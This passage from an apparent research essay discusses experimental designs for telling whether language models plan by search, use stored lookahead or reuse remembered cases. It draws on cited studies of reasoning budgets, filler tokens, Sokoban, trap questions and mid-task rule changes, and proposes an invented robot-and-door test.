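steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

The time a task takes people isn't a steady measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

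## A set of tests that could tell planning from case reuse

To find out how a model chose its steps, researchers have to change one part of the problem and compare the result with the effects expected from planning and from case reuse. A score isn't enough, even on a week-long task. The table lists the expected effects for a model that only plans and for one that only reuses cases.

| What the researcher changes | Search | Stored lookahead | Case reuse |
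| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More room to reason, same examples | The model avoids deeper dead ends | Little change | Gains stop once the old solution is fully adapted |
| Different examples, same room to reason | Little change, if the prompt states the rules | Little change | Accuracy depends on how well the examples' plans fit |
| Meaningless filler instead of reasoning | Accuracy falls to what the model can work out internally | Little change | Simple copying still works, but long adaptations fail |
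| The usual first move leads to a dead end | The model avoids it if the dead end is within reach | The model avoids it if training covered such dead ends | The model makes the usual move |
| A rule or goal changes midway | The model revises every step affected, including early ones | The model keeps its old choices, unless training covered the change | The model repairs the step that fails and keeps the rest |

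Models probably mix these methods, so the results will rarely match one column exactly. A single test isn't enough because each change removes a different confound.

### More or less room to reason

A newer model usually writes longer traces than an older one, but it has also learned from more cases. Varying one model's reasoning budget while keeping the problems and examples fixed removes this confound.

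Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, did this by cutting off a model's trace between 10% and 90% of the way through and asking for an answer. On mathematics and programming problems, accuracy was generally higher when the cut came later. But after an early cut, models often kept reasoning in the answer itself, so a budget has to cover the whole reply. Some of these answers were up to ten times as long as usual, and in programming tasks the extra reasoning appeared in code comments.

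Asking a model to be brief doesn't control the budget either. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked to keep to 256, and 735 when allowed 1,024. Its accuracy on school mathematics was the same in both cases, but this is weak evidence about the value of reasoning because the actual lengths differed much less than the requested limits.

Accuracy that rises with more tokens fits both search and a long adaptation of an old solution, though the shape of the curve can give a clue. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) gave a language model plans of 25 to 200 tokens written by another model. On school mathematics, even 25 tokens helped, and the gains levelled off after about 100. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, plans of 25 or 50 tokens slightly lowered accuracy, but going from 50 to 100 tokens raised it by 14.5 percentage points.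 An unfinished search is often useless, which would explain the jump, but half of a remembered solution is often useless too.

Researchers can tell planning from case reuse by varying both the depth of the problem and the token budget, because only a complete search needs several times more tokens for each extra level of depth.

### Different examples, same budget

If a model does better with a new set of examples, it may have copied from them, or the examples may have prompted it to reason for longer. Keeping the reasoning budget the same rules out longer reasoning as the explanation. The sets should also be equally long, because a longer prompt can itself lower accuracy.

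The Blocksworld experiments with chosen examples came close to this design, and four examples with fitting plans worked much better than a hundred random ones. But the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, didn't write long reasoning traces. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) tested o1-mini, which does, and gave it a general strategy for Blocksworld instead of solved cases. o1-mini then used about 2,000 fewer reasoning tokens per problem, a drop of 30%, probably because part of its usual trace had gone into finding a method. With a tight token budget, the same help might have raised accuracy instead, so a study that varies the budget has to report both accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens used.

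Researchers can also keep the cases the same and change what a model does with them. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a model called Agima, which can read and draw images, to play Sokoban by drawing the board after each move it considers. All versions learned from the same two-box puzzles. One version followed a single line of play, another also tried alternatives at some steps, and another compared whole plans. On new two-box puzzles with hidden deadlocks, these three versions solved 22%, 30% and 60%, respectively.

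These differences can't come from the puzzles, which were the same for every version, but the training traces differed slightly. A trace that compares plans can include failed ones, which gives the model more to remember as well as a way of looking ahead. The advantage of comparing plans also disappeared with four boxes, where the version that compared plans solved 24% and the one that followed a single line solved 27%.

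### Filler instead of reasoning

Replacing the trace with the same number of meaningless tokens shows how much of the gain comes from the trace's content and how much from the extra computation.

*Reading Between the Dots* found that the benefit of filler grows with the number of tokens, then levels off and eventually declines. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which commercial models gained nothing from dots. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers can learn to use filler, but only with detailed supervision, and that it helps on tasks that can be done in parallel. A model might therefore use filler to compare many first moves at once, but filler should help much less with working through a long line of play.

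The study of Agima includes a control of this kind for planning. While the model was planning, the researchers swapped the boards it had drawn for other images. The table shows the percentage of four-box Sokoban puzzles the model solved when it saw the real board only once every five moves.

| Images the model saw while planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Its own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 |
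| Blank grey images | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| The last real board, repeated | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct images of each future board | 43 | 81 | 69 |
| None (a version trained without images) | 2 | 1 | 23 |

The content of the images mattered, since blank images took up as much room but were almost useless. In the maze, the model did worse with blank images than the version that had never used images. Part of that drop must have come from giving the model input unlike anything in its training. Correct images helped a great deal in Pacman but hardly at all in Sokoban, so most of the remaining Sokoban failures came from choosing bad moves rather than mispredicting the board.

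### Dead ends that appear later

A model can make a good first move without planning, because that move is usually good. A test can remove this confound by using problems in which the usual move fails several steps later.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such traps into questions that a model answers by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. A first link counted as a trap if it looked like one of the best choices but made the answer unreachable or much further away. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with several rules for choosing links.

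| Rule for choosing links | Fell into the trap at the first step |
| --- | ---: |
| Take the link that looks best | 55.6% |
| Keep the eight partial paths that look best so far | 71.9% |
| Simulate two steps ahead from each link | 23.6% |

The rules did equally well when Wang and colleagues forced the right first link, and all of them failed when the trap was forced instead. The difference between the rules therefore came from their first choice, and considering more paths did not make up for failing to look further along them.

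The experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning. They assume that a reasoning model always takes the step that looks best, whereas a model that reasons freely in writing can try a step, reject it and go back. They also defined the traps with the same score that the first two rules use to pick links, so those rules were bound to choose many traps.

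Their proof about fixed lookahead is more useful for designing tests. If a model looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and no single reward is larger than R, there are problems in which it loses at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

compared with the best plan, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof puts each reward one step beyond the model's reach. A model that looks three steps ahead in a 13-step task can miss three full rewards. A test should therefore place dead ends at several distances and record where the model starts to fail.

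Recent models fall into such traps. On the Sokoban puzzles with hidden deadlocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% with two boxes, 42% with three and 19% with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44%, 23% and 17%. But extra boxes make a puzzle harder in several ways, so these figures don't measure depth. The task is also visual, so a model may fail because it misreads the board.

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) uses a solver to check after every push whether the puzzle can still be solved, which identifies the fatal push exactly. The solver also labels the cause of each deadlock. Some deadlocks, such as a box stuck in a corner, are obvious at once, while others take a full search to prove. A test could use this method to measure each puzzle's depth by counting the moves between the fatal push and an obvious deadlock.

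Altered versions of famous puzzles test more directly how strongly a known case influences a model. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changed a condition in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 fell back on the familiar solution. Case reuse predicts this error, but a model might also mistake the change for a typo, so the prompt should say that the change is deliberate.

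### A change midway

A model that remembers a complete plan can pass any test that ends when the plan is written. Changing a rule or goal partway through the test makes that plan wrong but leaves most of the problem the same.

Psychologists have long used this method on animals in mazes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains how it can distinguish three ways of choosing a route. An animal that has stored only how good each turn is will keep making its old choices after the food moves, until new experience corrects them. An animal that works out routes from a map can choose correctly the first time. A third, intermediate kind of animal has stored which places each turn eventually leads to. It can adjust at once when the food moves, but not when someone blocks a passage, because its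 stored predictions are then wrong. Moving the food, which changes the goal, therefore tests something different from blocking a passage, which changes the rules.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave eight models from 2023 such tests in words. In one, room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. Then either room 5 turns out to hold $100, or the doors change so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The models did well only on simpler tasks that required only remembering a route. On harder tasks, they invented impossible routes or went in loops.

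In both versions of this example, the right choice switches from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched after any change would pass. A better test would include changes that leave the best choice the same.

#### Which steps change

Making only a few small edits to a plan after a change is not a reliable sign of case reuse, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. They cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in finished travel plans and compared three ways of revising them. The table gives the results for cases that had a solution. The two systems with a language model used Gemini 3.8 Flash.

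| Method | Solved, one cancellation | Parts of the plan kept | Solved, two or three cancellations |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A model states the requirements and a solver builds a new plan | 96% | 65% | 93% |
| A classical program repairs the plan, backtracking if necessary | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| A model edits the plan directly | 84% | 93% | 67% |

The classical program searches, yet it kept as much of the plan as the model's direct edits did. The direct edits failed more often when several things went wrong at once, as we would expect from case reuse, but the trips were also different. Yuan and colleagues also told each system how to revise the plan, so the study doesn't show what a model would do by itself.

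There can be good reasons to keep most of a plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) sets out the costs. Suppose that repair costs c_R in computation, changes D_R of the plan and gives a result that is worse by Δ than the best new plan. If replanning costs c_P and changes D_P, and each unit of change costs σ, repair is the better choice when

Δ + c_R + σD_R < c_P + σD_P

Even a perfect planner would make few edits if changes were penalized, so the test instructions should state that changes carry no penalty. The evaluation should look at which steps the model changes. The most informative case is one where the new rule blocks a late step but the only solution is to change an early one.

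A model may also fail to revise a plan because it treats new information as unreliable. Wu and colleagues corrected a detail of the problem while models were reasoning, and accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late. The models often treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the original version of the problem. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the correction, solved this on the easier mathematics problems and helped on harder ones.

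Researchers should also tell the agent about the change, because agents often miss changes they have to discover themselves. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents were more reliable at noticing that a new factor had started to matter than that a known factor had reversed its effect. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that unlocked a door, saw that it was still closed, and spent its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

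### An invented test

The following test is invented, and nobody has run it. A robot has to leave a building and can't go back through a door. Its badge has a colour, and each door opens only for certain colours and repaints the badge. The badge opens four doors in the starting room and two in each later room. Behind three of the first four doors, every route ends after exactly d doors, counting the first, in a room where the badge opens no doors. Behind the other, one route continues to the exit. The model reads all the rules and has to name the first door on the route to the exit.

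There are 60 puzzles at each depth, and each of the four doors is right in 15 of them. A model that guesses gets about 15 right, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 3.4. It reaches 22 about 3% of the time, so across twelve separate results there is about a 30% chance that guessing reaches 22 at least once. A threshold of 24 is safer because guessing reaches it less than 1% of the time.

The researchers first check that the model can apply a single rule, such as finding the badge's new colour. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) went further and gave models solving sliding-tile puzzles a list of the legal moves at every turn. None of the models solved a puzzle, and most returned to earlier positions. However, the prompt showed only the previous move, so a model had little chance of noticing a longer loop. The robot test avoids this problem because the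 robot can't loop and the model can keep its own record.

#### Depth and budget

Behind each first door are 2ᵈ − 1 positions. Suppose that a model explores them one door at a time without mistakes, uses 20 tokens per position, and guesses among the remaining doors when its tokens run out. It would get these average scores out of 60:

| Depth of the dead ends | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
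| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 60 |
| 10 | 16 | 17 | 24 |

With four times as many tokens, a search can go two levels deeper. Real models make mistakes, so their scores would be lower, but it would be strong evidence of search if the depth at which scores drop increased by two levels with each fourfold increase in tokens. If replacing the reasoning with dots removed this pattern, extra computation alone couldn't explain it.

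A model that relies on stored lookahead should get similar scores across each row. Because the rules are new, training can't have taught the model which doors are good, though it may have learned a general preference that helps, such as keeping a badge colour that opens many doors. A model that relies on case reuse should also score about 15 throughout if it has no useful example.

#### Helpful and misleading examples

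The researchers then add one solved puzzle to each prompt, keeping the length the same. At depth 8 with 16,000 tokens, the pure methods would give these scores:

| Solved puzzle in the prompt | Search | Stored lookahead | Case reuse |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| An unrelated building | 60 | Same in all three rows | About 15 |
| The same building with new names | 60 | Same in all three rows | 60 |
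| Almost the same building, with one rule changed so that the old door is a trap | 60 | Same in all three rows | 0 |

The mistakes in the last row matter as much as the score. If a model makes 45 mistakes by guessing, it will choose the door copied from the example in about 15 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If it chooses that door in 30 of them, it is almost certainly relying on the example.

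One test changes the problem midway. After the robot has gone through two doors, the researchers tell the model that a door further along the route no longer opens. The only way out now requires a different choice at the next door. A model that searches changes that choice, while one that repairs its old plan only near the blocked door keeps it and looks for a detour that doesn't exist.

#### Results that would settle little

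If every score were near 60, the model might have found a shortcut, such as working back from the exit through only a few possible rooms. Scores near 15 everywhere would mean only that no method had worked.

A score of 45 at depth 8 with 1,000 tokens would rule out the complete search described above, which wouldn't fit in that many tokens. If the score stayed at 45 with a misleading example, case reuse would be unlikely too. But the test still couldn't distinguish stored lookahead from a short search guided by a good heuristic, or from a search within the model's activations.

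The most likely result is a mixture, such as scores of 55 with a helpful example, 40 with an unrelated one and 25 with a misleading one, all rising with the budget. A model would produce this if it started from the example and then searched for repairs, or if it searched on some puzzles and copied on others. Only the results for individual puzzles could help to distinguish these two explanations.

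### What behaviour can't settle

A large enough store of cases could contain any list of answers, and new puzzles make such a store less plausible without ruling it out. Russek and colleagues describe a subtler problem. A system that stores values can update them between choices by replaying past experience, and may then make the same choices as a system that searches. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes using success on a two-step decision task to draw conclusions about the inner workings of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

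Researchers with access to the weights can look for the process itself by intervening on activations, as in the rhyming experiments. Nainani and colleagues mention earlier work that found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead in the chess engine Leela, and of upcoming box moves in a network that plays Sokoban. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained GPT-2 models to move around grids. A model that learned from random walks built something like a map, and by its middle layers it no longer needed the record of directions taken. Models that learned from shortest paths relied on that record in every layer. A score for reaching the goal might not reveal this difference, even though the difference would affect how well each model handled a new route.

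With access to the training data, researchers could withhold whole families of cases, as Hu and colleagues did with addition. Deleting exact copies isn't enough. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can reproduce a passage word for word even if the passage wasn't in its training data, presumably from overlapping pieces. To test planning, researchers would also have to withhold problems with similar plans.

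### How each side could reply

A model that follows a search procedure is planning in the sense used here, because it works out where actions lead. This holds even if the model is reusing the procedure as a single remembered case, which it may be, since many textbooks describe it. If a model's scores match the search table, a defender of case reuse therefore needs a stronger argument than that the procedure was remembered. They could find solved puzzles with the same structure in the training data and show that accuracy falls without them.

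If the model copies the door from the misleading example, a defender of search could say that the prompt implied the example was relevant. The researchers can test this by adding a sentence to the prompt that says some examples are misleading. The defender could also say that 20 tokens per position were too few. The researchers can check the traces for this, and if the defender is right, a larger token budget should improve the score.

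A score of 15 is compatible with stored lookahead, because the model never trained on these rules. The fair test is to train it on thousands of first doors in one set of buildings and then change a rule. If the model relies on stored lookahead, it should score high before the change, even without reasoning, and keep making the old choices afterward.

That defender could also cite Yan and colleagues, who propose that a model's first steps are worse when the prompt is unlike its own writing. Researchers could test this by having the model describe the building in its own words, without trying any moves, before it chooses a door. If this raised its score more than the same amount of filler did, the unfamiliar prompt would be a plausible cause of the earlier mistakes.
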